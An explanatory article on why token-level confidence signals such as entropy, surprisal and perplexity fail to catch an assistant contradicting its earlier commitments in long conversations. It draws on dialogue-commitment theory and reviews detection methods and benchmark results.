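# What per-step output distributions miss in long conversations, and how checks against earlier commitments help

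## What are commitments, contradictions and per-step signals?

A large language model, which powers chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece it could produce, and engineers often use those probabilities to gauge the model's confidence. Even when the model appears confident at every step, its reply can still conflict with something the assistant said or promised much earlier in the conversation. Describing that conflict requires terms from both information theory, which measures the uncertainty of each choice, and the philosophy of dialogue, which describes what people commit themselves to by speaking.

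In a fictional long chat, someone plans a city trip with an assistant. In turn 4, the assistant says that the museum is closed on Mondays and promises to keep meals free of nuts. In turn 38, it writes a plan for Monday with the museum in the morning and walnut cake afterwards. A reader who saw only turn 38 would find nothing wrong with it. Similar failures occur in tests. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark in which models narrate interactive stories, found that six leading models could write fluently and still lose logical consistency over a long interaction. Factual conflicts made up between 40% and 68% of the failures.

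### How a model writes, and what the signals measure

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token on the list. These probabilities, which add up to 1, are the next-token distribution. The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the software picks a special end marker.

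The probability of a whole reply $y$, made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation before the reply and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply already written. In turn 38, $x$ includes the promise from turn 4, provided the software still passes the full conversation to the model. But nothing in the formula distinguishes the promise, which is a few dozen tokens among thousands, from the rest of the conversation.

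A per-step signal is any number computed from next-token distributions as the model generates text. Four such signals are common, and an example with two tokens is enough to calculate them. Suppose the text ends "On Mondays the museum is", the only possible next tokens are *closed* and *open*, and the model gives *closed* a probability of 0.9 and *open* 0.1.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the next token is *closed*, the surprisal is 0.15 bits; if it is *open*, it is 3.32 bits.

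Entropy is the surprisal to expect before the pick, averaged over all the possible tokens with their probabilities as weights:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v) = 0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

An even split between the two tokens would give 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and complete certainty would give 0. Swapping the probabilities, so that *open* has 0.9, leaves the entropy at 0.47 bits, because entropy depends on how concentrated the probability is and not on which token has most of it.

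Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal over a stretch of text. If the model gave the two tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average surprisal is 0.58 bits and the perplexity is about 1.49. That is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among one and a half equally likely tokens at each step. Because perplexity depends on an average, a single odd token hardly changes it. In a 200-token reply, replacing a token of 0.15 bits with one of 3.32 bits raises the average by about 0.016 bits.

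Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same tokens, $P$ and a reference $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

If the reference model splits its probability evenly between *closed* and *open*, the divergence of the first model from it is 0.53 bits. Identical distributions give 0. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters. The reference may be a different model or the same model given different text.

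Surprisal also depends heavily on which text the model is given. Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, computed it twice for each unit of a document, once given everything earlier in the document and once given only the current sentence or clause. The gap between the two measures how much the earlier text changed the model's predictions. In the museum chat, the word "museum" in a Monday plan is unsurprising given only its own sentence. Surprisal would reflect the contradiction only if the full conversation, including turn 4, made the word much less likely.

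*Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) tested that expectation with pairs of sentences, some of them contradictory. Each pair came in two versions, one in which the same speaker uttered both sentences and one in which a separator marked a change of speaker. People may disagree with each other but shouldn't contradict themselves, so a model that encodes some notion of a speaker's commitment should assign higher surprisal to a contradicting second sentence when the speaker stays the same. The test is meaningful only for models built for dialogue, because other models of the time did not encode a change of speaker.

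### What a speaker is committed to

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, holds that all speech acts bind the speaker to some extent, as promises do. In his example, a host asks a guest which vegetable she would like. She says endive, and he replies that he doesn't care and here is some rutabaga. The host never promised anything, but his question bound him to take some interest in the answer. In this wide sense, a commitment is something a speaker has said in the conversation that binds the speaker until he or she withdraws it. Meanwhile, other people rely on it. Krabbe observes that when someone drops a commitment in an argument, the other side loses something it was counting on to make a case. Similarly, the traveller in the museum chat may have made other plans for Monday.

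Turn 4 contains two kinds of commitment. The statement that the museum is closed on Mondays is a factual commitment, about how things are. The promise about nuts is a behavioural commitment, about how the assistant will act or answer. An instruction the assistant has accepted, such as "keep every answer under 100 words", is also a behavioural commitment. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, a 2008 paper on interacting software agents, Singh calls the factual kind dialectical and the behavioural kind practical. The same words can express either kind. For example, a stock quote may be a claim about the price or a commitment to sell at that price.

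Singh writes a practical commitment as $C_{x,y}(r,u)$, which means that the debtor $x$ is committed to the creditor $y$ to bring about $u$ if condition $r$ holds. For the nut promise, the assistant is the debtor, the traveller is the creditor, $r$ is that the assistant suggests a meal, and $u$ is that the meal has no nuts in it. In Singh's logic, a commitment lapses once $u$ is true. This suits a one-off task such as delivering a parcel, but the assistant's promise should still hold after one nut-free lunch. To keep it in force, $u$ has to cover the whole trip, and the assistant can then break the promise at any turn up to the last.

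In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin wanted to explain certain bad arguments as breaches of the rules of a dialogue, which required a running record of what each side had said. According to notes on the book at McMaster University, he introduced the commitment store, which holds the commitments each speaker makes at each turn. An assertion adds a proposition to the speaker's store, and a retraction removes it. In one of Hamblin's systems, as Krabbe recounts, a speaker retracts with the move "No commitment S". If a store contains both S and its negation, the other party may demand "Resolve S", and the speaker must then give up one of the two. A traveller who writes in turn 39 "You told me it was closed on Mondays, so which is it?" is making the same demand.

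A commitment is a proposition that someone has gone on record as accepting. Hamblin's model keeps commitments in a store that does not include beliefs. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*, see this as the most distinctive difference between his model and the standard philosophical picture of a rational agent, which starts from private beliefs and desires. Using commitments is convenient for language models because anyone can list what an assistant has written without first settling whether it believes anything.

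Still, it isn't always clear which commitments the store contains. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, divides it into a light side of explicit commitments and a dark side of commitments that others can only infer from a speaker's general position or conduct. For example, the assistant promised nut-free meals and didn't mention snacks on the train, but the traveller could reasonably presume that the promise covers those too.

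Krabbe also separates assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from mere concessions, which the speaker only allows the other side to use. If the traveller mentions landing on Sunday and the assistant agrees to plan around it, the assistant has conceded the date and does not have to defend it.

Krabbe notes that when a speaker retracts one reason in an argument, the other reasons that worked together with it are usually withdrawn too. Yamada (2012), in *Dynamic Logic of Propositional Commitments*, gives a general rule that after a retraction, the speaker should have exactly the commitments he or she would have had if that one assertion had never happened and every other move had. Hamblin's commitment stores are still used. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) adopts them, including the retract move, and in *Evaluating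 the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) a language model adds and removes the commitments.

### Falsehood, contradiction, forgetting and revision

A cross-turn contradiction is a reply that conflicts with a commitment from an earlier turn that still stands, either because both cannot be true or because the assistant cannot comply with both. Turn 38 contains two, and seeing them takes the small inferences that nobody can tour a closed museum and that walnuts are nuts. In Yamada's logic, speakers are responsible for what follows from their words by strict logic, so someone who dislikes a consequence ought to withdraw some of what she said.

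Turn 38 can contradict turn 4 without being false. If the museum changed its hours last year and now opens on Mondays, turn 4 was false and the plan in turn 38 would work, but the two turns still contradict each other. If turn 38 had instead repeated that the museum is closed, the assistant would have been consistent but wrong. In Yamada's logic, a commitment to a proposition does not make it true, and one speaker's commitments can be inconsistent with each other. Catching the falsehood takes outside information about the museum, while the transcript and ordinary knowledge of the world are enough to catch the contradiction.

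Silent forgetting happens when a constraint stops affecting the replies and nobody mentions it. It may go on for a long time without producing a contradiction. If the nut promise stops affecting the replies in turn 20 and the assistant happens to suggest tomato soup, it keeps the promise by luck, and the lapse becomes visible only with the walnut cake. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long simulated conversations with constraints taken from real conversations, found that models follow even a single constraint less accurately as the conversation gets longer.

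A falling score of this kind doesn't show whether a model has lost the constraint or still has it available but fails to apply it. The second does seem to happen. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes how a model can acknowledge a correction and still give an answer shaped by the interpretation that the correction should have ruled out. An assistant that proposed walnut cake in turn 38 might likewise repeat its promise about nuts perfectly when asked in turn 39, so "forgetting" only loosely describes what an observer sees.

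An open revision changes an earlier commitment and makes the change clear to the other party. The assistant could have written, "I said the museum was closed on Mondays, but its website now lists Monday hours, so let's go then." The plan is the same as in turn 38, but it contradicts no current commitment because the revision removes the old claim from the store. An open revision can still be a bad idea. The traveller can also ask for a revision by saying that nuts are fine after all.

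Whether a promise can be cancelled depends on who asks. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a study of chats with several participants, found that smaller models accepted a cancellation from the person they had made the promise to and later lost track of it. Larger models tended to drop a promise when any speaker asked. The paper advises builders to record each promise's status, who changed it, and who can claim it.

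### Natural language inference

Researchers often use natural language inference (NLI) to find contradictions automatically. In NLI, a program decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The museum is closed on Mondays" entails "The museum does not open every day of the week", contradicts "The museum opens at ten on Mondays", and is neutral towards "The museum has a good café".

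Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) applied the task to conversation in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*. Their opening example is a chatbot that answers one question about its job with "i'm a lawyer" and a second with "i'm a doctor". A person could be both, but they count the pair as a contradiction because they include any two utterances that the same persona would be unlikely to produce. This standard is looser than logical incompatibility. It catches replies that would strike a listener as wrong, but it also flags the occasional speaker who has two professions.

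They also assume that every contradiction lies within a pair of sentences, and they leave aside any that take more than two to express. Suppose that in a slightly longer museum chat, the assistant says in turn 4 that the museum is closed on Mondays, confirms in turn 20 that the 12th is a Monday, and suggests the museum for the 12th in turn 38. Any two of these statements are compatible, so a program that compares them two at a time would miss the contradiction among all three.

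## Why can a model contradict itself while every step looks confident?

Each per-step signal describes one position in the text, but the model computes every next-token distribution from the whole conversation so far. In turn 38 of the museum chat, each probability therefore already depends on turn 4. If the model predicts well what a consistent assistant would write, it should give a Monday visit to the museum a tiny probability, and surprisal should jump if the visit appears anyway.

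*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes next-symbol entropy, which conditions on all the preceding text, from *m*-local entropy, which conditions on only the last *m* − 1 symbols. A monitor attached to a chat assistant computes the full-context version.

This objection is right about what goes into the model, but an input can be present and have almost no effect on the output. Surprisal is then especially poor at catching contradictions, because a model rarely writes a token it gives a low probability. Suppose, for illustration, that turn 4 has its full effect in half of all such chats and none in the other half. With the full effect, the museum gets a probability of 0.01 in the Monday plan. A visit would stand out with a surprisal of 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), but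 the model writes it in only one of every hundred of these chats. With no effect, the museum gets 0.9, so the model writes it nine times in ten, with a surprisal of 0.11 nats. About 99% of the contradictions that reach a reader would therefore have low surprisal.

There is some evidence that language models rely heavily on nearby text. Someya and colleagues shuffled English sentences in ways that left next-symbol entropy unchanged but made the last few symbols less useful for predicting the next one. Transformers, the networks behind most current chat assistants, learned the shuffled text less well, as did LSTMs, an older type of network. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that low perplexity on a very long text may show only that a model handles local information well. Neither work tested contradictions, and why early turns lose influence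 is a question about the network's internals.

### Confident in the wrong word

Suppose the Monday plan has reached "start the morning at the", and the next word can only be *museum* or *park*. If turn 4 has its intended effect, the model might give *park* a probability of 0.9 and *museum* 0.1. If turn 4 has no effect, and city trips in the training data usually start with a museum, the probabilities might be reversed. The entropy is 0.325 nats in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which word is more likely.

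*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this sort of failure must exist for one very simple task. The model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop mark, and must copy the string exactly. Suppose the model is a Transformer with the usual ways of encoding position, and it copies any number of zeros correctly and with high confidence. If the last zero is changed to a one, the effect on the output distributions shrinks towards nothing as the string gets longer. Past some length, the model still writes all zeros, almost as confidently as before, and gets the last symbol wrong. The proof covers any endless string that the model copies confidently, not only zeros.

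The paper tests this on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. Both behaved roughly as the proof predicts. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

The proof shows only that such inputs exist, not how often they occur in conversation. Copying bits is also very different from planning a trip. Still, the museum chat has a similar structure, because one short item in a long input determines which output is right, and the model can be confident even when that item has had no effect.

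In the copying task, the researchers scored the model against the correct string, so the error produced one large surprisal, at the last position, but averaging over the whole string hid it. A monitor in a live chat has no correct string, so it computes the surprisal of the token the model actually wrote. In the copying example, the model gave that token nearly all the probability, so its surprisal would be small even before averaging.

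Even a very confident distribution can carry some information about whether the model is wrong about a fact. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether the remaining entropy could separate wrong answers from right ones among answers to which models gave a probability of at least 0.95. The AUROC was 0.686 for one model and 0.732 for another. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is less clear whether entropy also helps detect an ignored promise, since the model may have had no competing option when it wrote the walnut cake into the plan.

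### One token in two hundred

Now suppose turn 4 has some effect, enough to pull the decisive word from odds of 90/10 to 50/50. Its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. In a 200-token reply, the average entropy rises by

$$\frac{0.693 - 0.325}{200} \approx 0.0018 \text{ nats}$$

These numbers are also illustrative, but the proportions are realistic enough to show the difficulty. If the same reply calls the old town "charming" where nine other adjectives were equally likely, that harmless choice has an entropy of 2.303 nats and adds 0.0115 to the average, about six times as much as the contradiction adds.

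Taking the maximum instead of the average doesn't help, because the adjective still scores higher, 2.303 to 0.693. A threshold low enough to catch the museum would also flag every free choice of words. Looking only at the tokens that express a particular claim helps a little. When Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) did this in *IUQ* for factual errors in generated biographies, the highest token entropy within each claim reached an average AUROC of 0.638.

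Researchers found the same dilution when they used perplexity to judge how well models handle long texts. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a test in which a model must find a number in a long list. Most of the answer consists of words like "the content in line such-and-such is", which any model can predict from the question alone. Only the number depends on the list. Perplexity on the number alone tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the remaining words showed almost no relation to it.

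To find the key tokens in ordinary text, Fang and colleagues computed each token's log probability twice, once with the full text before it and once with only the most recent part. A token counts as key if the full text raises its log probability by more than 2, which multiplies its probability at least sevenfold. It must also be reasonably predictable with the full text, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict whatever the context. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 in log probability.

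Their measure, LongPPL, is perplexity over only the key tokens. They computed it for a range of models on 50 of the reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. A good measure should correlate strongly and negatively with those scores, since lower perplexity is supposed to mean a better model.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
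| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The probabilities evidently did contain information about the use of distant text, and averaging over every token buried it.

Distant text can help a model predict many tokens slightly and a few decisively. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the available context made over 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. This is compatible with the findings of Fang and colleagues, who counted only large improvements, because this study counted any improvement, however small.

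However, LongPPL would not work for detecting contradictions in a single reply. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that its estimates were often unstable, and sometimes extremely high, for texts with fewer than 10 key tokens, and excluded those texts. A Monday plan could easily contain only one or two. LongPPL's advantage over ordinary perplexity may also disappear on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways to write out reasoning steps and reported rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

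### One plan, many wordings

A contradiction is a conflict between two propositions, but a next-token distribution assigns probabilities only to words. The assistant could propose the same visit with "start at the museum", "spend the morning with the Monets" or "be at the gallery when the doors open". The word *museum* could also appear in a consistent sentence, such as "The museum is shut, so take the tram to the park."

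Differences in wording distort entropy even over whole replies. If the model is certain to propose the museum but has four equally likely ways of putting it, the entropy over replies is 1.386 nats. If it is equally likely to propose the museum or the park, with one wording for each, the entropy is 0.693 nats, half as high even though the plan is less certain.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed a measure to remove this effect. Their software samples several answers to the same question, ten in their main tests. An NLI program or a general language model then sorts the answers into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. Asked for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one cluster. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a cluster $c$, and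 rescaling so that the clusters sum to 1, gives $P(c \mid x)$. Semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each cluster can stand in for $P(c \mid x)$. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over word sequences without grouping them by meaning.

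Suppose we sample turn 38 of the museum chat ten times. If six plans start at the museum and four at the park, semantic entropy is 0.673 nats, and a monitor could reasonably flag the model's indecision. If all ten start at the museum, they form one cluster with probability 1, and since log 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0, however different the wordings are. The method compares the ten plans only with each other, not with turn 4. The samples also share the same conversation, so if turn 4 has no influence on one of them, it probably has none on the rest.

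Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary with the random seed, and they explicitly exclude answers that are wrong every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates this limitation with a question to which a model gave five wrong answers. All five had the same meaning, so the semantic entropy was 0.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much worse error detection gets when a model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if it was the model's most likely answer and fifteen random samples all had the same meaning. For one Llama model on science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since semantic entropy measures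 disagreement between samples and self-consistent errors are those on which the samples agree. But the AUROC of a score based on token probabilities, which the definition doesn't use, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.63. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

Common misconceptions produce the same pattern. On a benchmark built from them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy was only slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones (AUROC 0.58). *The Alignment Paradox* found that agreement between samples did little better than guessing among very confident answers (0.535 and 0.516). The entropy left in the distribution did better on those answers.

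Agreement between answers may be even weaker evidence of correctness when a model writes out its reasoning first. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights, prompt and training the same. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The match rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, rising, for example, from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. Reasoning also reduces errors, so the increase might occur because the remaining errors come from harder problems. But when he kept only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the match rate still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

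All of these tests used single questions with no earlier conversation, and the models were wrong about facts or calculations. An assistant that ignores turn 4 fails for a different reason, so the percentages can't be applied to it. The arithmetic still applies, because unanimous samples give a semantic entropy of 0 regardless of why they agree.

### After the first wrong clause

Once the assistant has written "start at the museum", it adds details that fit, such as that the museum opens at ten, the café is on the ground floor, and the sculpture garden is worth half an hour. Each detail gets a high probability because it follows naturally from the text just before it. As the assistant adds more of them, the reply looks more confident on average, even though the suggestion to start at the museum was a mistake.

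Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this within single answers in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then backed it up with a false claim. In a separate check, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Those models are old now, but Fan and colleagues describe the same behaviour in newer ones. In their example, a model gets a man's profession wrong and makes up a whole biography to match. Several sampled biographies look much alike, but the model gives inconsistent answers about his profession in a fresh session. Fan and colleagues observe that a long answer rarely contradicts itself because each token depends on the text before it, which in the museum chat ends with the mistaken clause.

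The effect on probabilities is simple to write down. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, separate the probability of an answer $a$ given the question $q$ from its probability given the question and one particular line of reasoning $r$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(a \mid r, q)\,P(r \mid q)$$

The left side is the model's overall confidence in the answer. A per-step signal uses only $P(a \mid r, q)$ for the reasoning the model happened to write, which tends to be higher. In the Monday plan, $r$ is the opening clause. If the model was evenly divided between museum and park, and gives "opens at ten" a probability of 0.99 once the museum is in the text, a monitor that starts reading at "opens" measures 0.99, even though the model's overall probability of telling the traveller about a museum that opens at ten is only about 0.5.

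Nobody can compute the full sum because there are too many possible lines of reasoning. Li and colleagues approximate it by tracing which earlier tokens the answer depends on most, keeping at most ten, and trying alternatives to one token at a time. This corrects some of the overconfidence. It could reveal that the model chose the museum by chance, but if turn 4 had no influence and the model was sure of the museum from the start, the corrected confidence would still be high.

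### Comparing the reply with and without turn 4

The same probabilities become much more useful if the software computes them twice. Fang and colleagues removed all the distant text at once in order to find tokens that depend on it. To test a single commitment, one can remove only the turn that contains it and see how much the probability of the reply changes:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \text{ without turn 4})$$

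Here $y$ is the reply as written, and $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. In the simplest case, only the choice between museum and park depends on turn 4, and the earlier example probabilities give three outcomes.

| The plan starts at | Probability with turn 4 | Probability without it | $\Delta$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the park, because turn 4 had its effect | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
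| the museum, by an unlucky draw | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.20 |
| the museum, because turn 4 had no effect | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Entropy with the full conversation is 0.325 nats in all three rows, but $\Delta$ is different in each. $\Delta$ also avoids most of the dilution. The choice among ten adjectives is equally open with and without turn 4, so it cancels out, as do the details that follow from the first mention of the museum. Because $\Delta$ is a sum over tokens and not an average, a long reply doesn't shrink the contribution of the one token that matters, although small differences at the other 199 can add some noise.

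The test by Fang and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work. When the task was to find a number in a list, most tokens of the number gained more than 2 from the full text, and most other tokens gained less than 0.5. Sorting the two groups by this difference alone was 85.6% accurate, and adding the condition about predictability raised the accuracy to 98.2%. However, looking up a number is easier than noticing that a plan conflicts with a closing day.

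A value near zero shows that turn 4 made little or no difference to the reply, which is a fault only if it should have made one. A reply about tram tickets, for example, would score zero and be fine. If the assistant repeated the closing day in turn 20, deleting turn 4 alone might change nothing, even though the model used the information. A positive value doesn't guarantee that the reply agrees with turn 4. The museum first came up in that turn, so deleting it might make the word *museum* less likely in turn 38 and give a positive score to a plan that contradicts turn 4. Replacing *closed* with *open* in turn 4, instead of deleting the turn, would keep the topic in place and avoid some of this problem.

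The choice of scoring model also matters. Fang and colleagues found that LongPPL no longer distinguished good models from bad ones when each model selected its own key tokens, presumably because a model that makes little use of distant text also finds few tokens that depend on it. An outside model with only 8 billion parameters selected them well enough. For the museum chat, this suggests running the comparison with two models. The assistant's own $\Delta$ shows whether turn 4 affected its reply, and a stronger model's $\Delta$ for the same reply gives an idea of whether it should have. A $\Delta$ of zero from the assistant and −2 from the stronger model would point to an ignored commitment.

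All this assumes someone already knows to remove turn 4. By turn 38 there are 37 earlier turns to try, and each needs another pass through the model. If the conflict depends on two earlier statements, such as the closing day and the date of that Monday, there are 666 pairs to try. Cutting all the distant text at once, as Fang and colleagues did, takes only one extra pass, but then we can't tell which turn mattered.

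A commitment record narrows the search. If it contains the entry "museum closed on Mondays, turn 4", the software can find that entry when a new plan mentions the museum or a Monday, and remove just that turn. The software can also compare the plan with what the entry says. This comparison is necessary because $\Delta$ measures only influence, and it can be zero for both the tram tickets and the museum visit.

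## What do per-step signals detect in measured conversations?

If a model can ignore a commitment and remain confident, many contradictions should have ordinary entropy and surprisal. Researchers could test this directly by collecting a model's own replies from long conversations, asking people to mark those that contradict an earlier turn, and checking how well entropy separates the marked replies from the others. None of the studies below does this. Two examine contradictions, but in chatbots from 2022 or earlier, using perplexity and lists of likely replies. The more recent studies measure whether a model completed a task, answered correctly or behaved like a reference model.

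### How probable are contradictory replies?

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) came closest to the direct test in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They trained a chatbot on Reddit threads and then on conversations between people playing invented characters. Then they took sentence pairs from Welleck and colleagues' Dialogue NLI data, which labels contradictions, and computed the chatbot's perplexity on the second sentence of each pair. If the chatbot had learned to avoid contradicting itself, its perplexity should have been highest on the contradictory sentences.

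| Second sentence | After one sentence: ordinary training | After one sentence: unlikelihood training | After a full dialogue: ordinary training | After a full dialogue: unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows from the first (same conversation) | 8.5 | 9.1 | – | – |
| follows from the first (matched by annotated facts) | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
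| contradicts the first | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |

With ordinary training, contradictions had much lower perplexity than neutral sentences. When the researchers paired the two, the neutral sentence had the lower perplexity only 18% of the time. They attributed this to shared words. In one example, the speaker has worked in real estate for 12 years. Repeating the sentence with "fifteen" in place of "12" gave a perplexity of 3.1, while a correct paraphrase gave 3.9. A monitor that flagged high perplexity would therefore have flagged harmless changes of subject more often than contradictions. With the full dialogue, the neutral sentence had the lower perplexity more often, but still only 36.8% of the time.

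This chatbot was tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to larger ones. The problem with shared words may be more general, since a contradiction is usually about the same subject as the statement it contradicts.

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to the tokens of a contradictory sentence $y$ after the context $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\sum_t \log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

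In a labelled contradiction, a token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11, so the training mostly pushes down contradictions to which the model gives high probability. Afterwards, contradictions had by far the highest perplexity, while perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. So perplexity can separate contradictions from other sentences if a model has been trained on labelled examples. This result is less useful for a monitor because people wrote the test sentences, and the contradictions that a trained model still writes are likely to be the ones the training failed to make improbable.

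In *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) studied replies that models produced themselves. They gave a chatbot a statement as its own previous turn, such as "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", followed by a yes-or-no question, such as "Aren't you in South Carolina?" A search then collected a list of ten highly probable replies, and an automatic classifier labeled each reply as a yes or a no. Certainty is the share of lists with at least one reply consistent with the statement, and variety is the average share of consistent replies in the lists that have at least one.

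The tests covered three sizes of Blender, a chatbot from Facebook. On questions where the consistent answer was no, 76.8% of the largest model's ten-reply lists contained at least one consistent reply (Certainty), and an average of 73.7% of the replies in those lists were consistent (Variety). Multiplying the two gives 57% consistent replies across all lists, so about 43% of the chatbot's likely replies contradicted the statement one turn earlier, when guessing would give 50%. In 23% of the lists, all ten replies contradicted it. The search that produced the lists favours probable replies, so few of these contradictions can have had high surprisal.

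Unlikelihood training helped here too. It cut the share of contradictory replies from 24% to 9% where the right answer was no, and from 59% to 12% where it was yes, compared with the same extra training without the penalty. However, the models only had to remember the previous turn, which is much easier than remembering turn 4 at turn 38.

### Resetting the conversation when entropy jumps

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, built a system that monitors entropy during a conversation and intervenes when it rises. After each reply, the software averages the entropy over all the reply's tokens to get $\bar H^{(t)}$ and subtracts the average from the previous turn:

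$$\Delta \bar H^{(t)} = \bar H^{(t)} - \bar H^{(t-1)}$$

If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software resets the conversation. It asks the model to rewrite all the user's messages so far as a single prompt, gives that prompt to a new session that doesn't include the earlier turns, and continues from the new answer.

The thresholds ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o. To set them, the researchers ran each model on about 80 examples built from school maths problems and recorded how entropy changed between turns. A model that normally solved about 90% of such problems got a threshold at the 90th percentile of those changes. The researchers kept each model's threshold the same for every other task.

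The experiments followed Laban and colleagues (2025), who split a complete instruction into about six pieces and revealed one per turn. The five tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools and captions for tables, and solving maths problems. Caption scores measured overlap with a reference text. In the other tasks, a conversation scored 100 if it had a correct answer at any turn and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

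| Model | Whole instruction at once | One piece per turn | All earlier pieces repeated each turn | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 75.6 |

Across five models, Khalid and colleagues report an average relative gain of 56.6% over the one-piece-per-turn baseline. But the resets don't seem frequent enough to explain the whole gain. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 pieces, or once in every eight or nine questions. Even if each reset turned a score of 0 into 100, its average score would rise by only about 12 points, but it rose by 24. The same calculation gives at most 16 points for GPT-4.1, which gained 21, and at most 21 for GPT-4o-mini, which gained 27.5. Uneven reset rates across tasks could account for some of the discrepancy. Khalid and colleagues also took the baseline scores from Laban and colleagues instead of rerunning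 the baseline, so other differences between the two sets of runs may have contributed.

A comparison with differently timed resets is more informative. Using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task, the researchers also tried resetting at random and after every five pieces. On tool calls, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, while fixed resets gained 8.5 and random ones 4.5, even though both used more resets. Entropy therefore seems to have been a useful signal for when to reset on that task. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points compared with 26 for the fixed schedule, but it used 96 resets compared with 44, so its advantage may have come from resetting more often.

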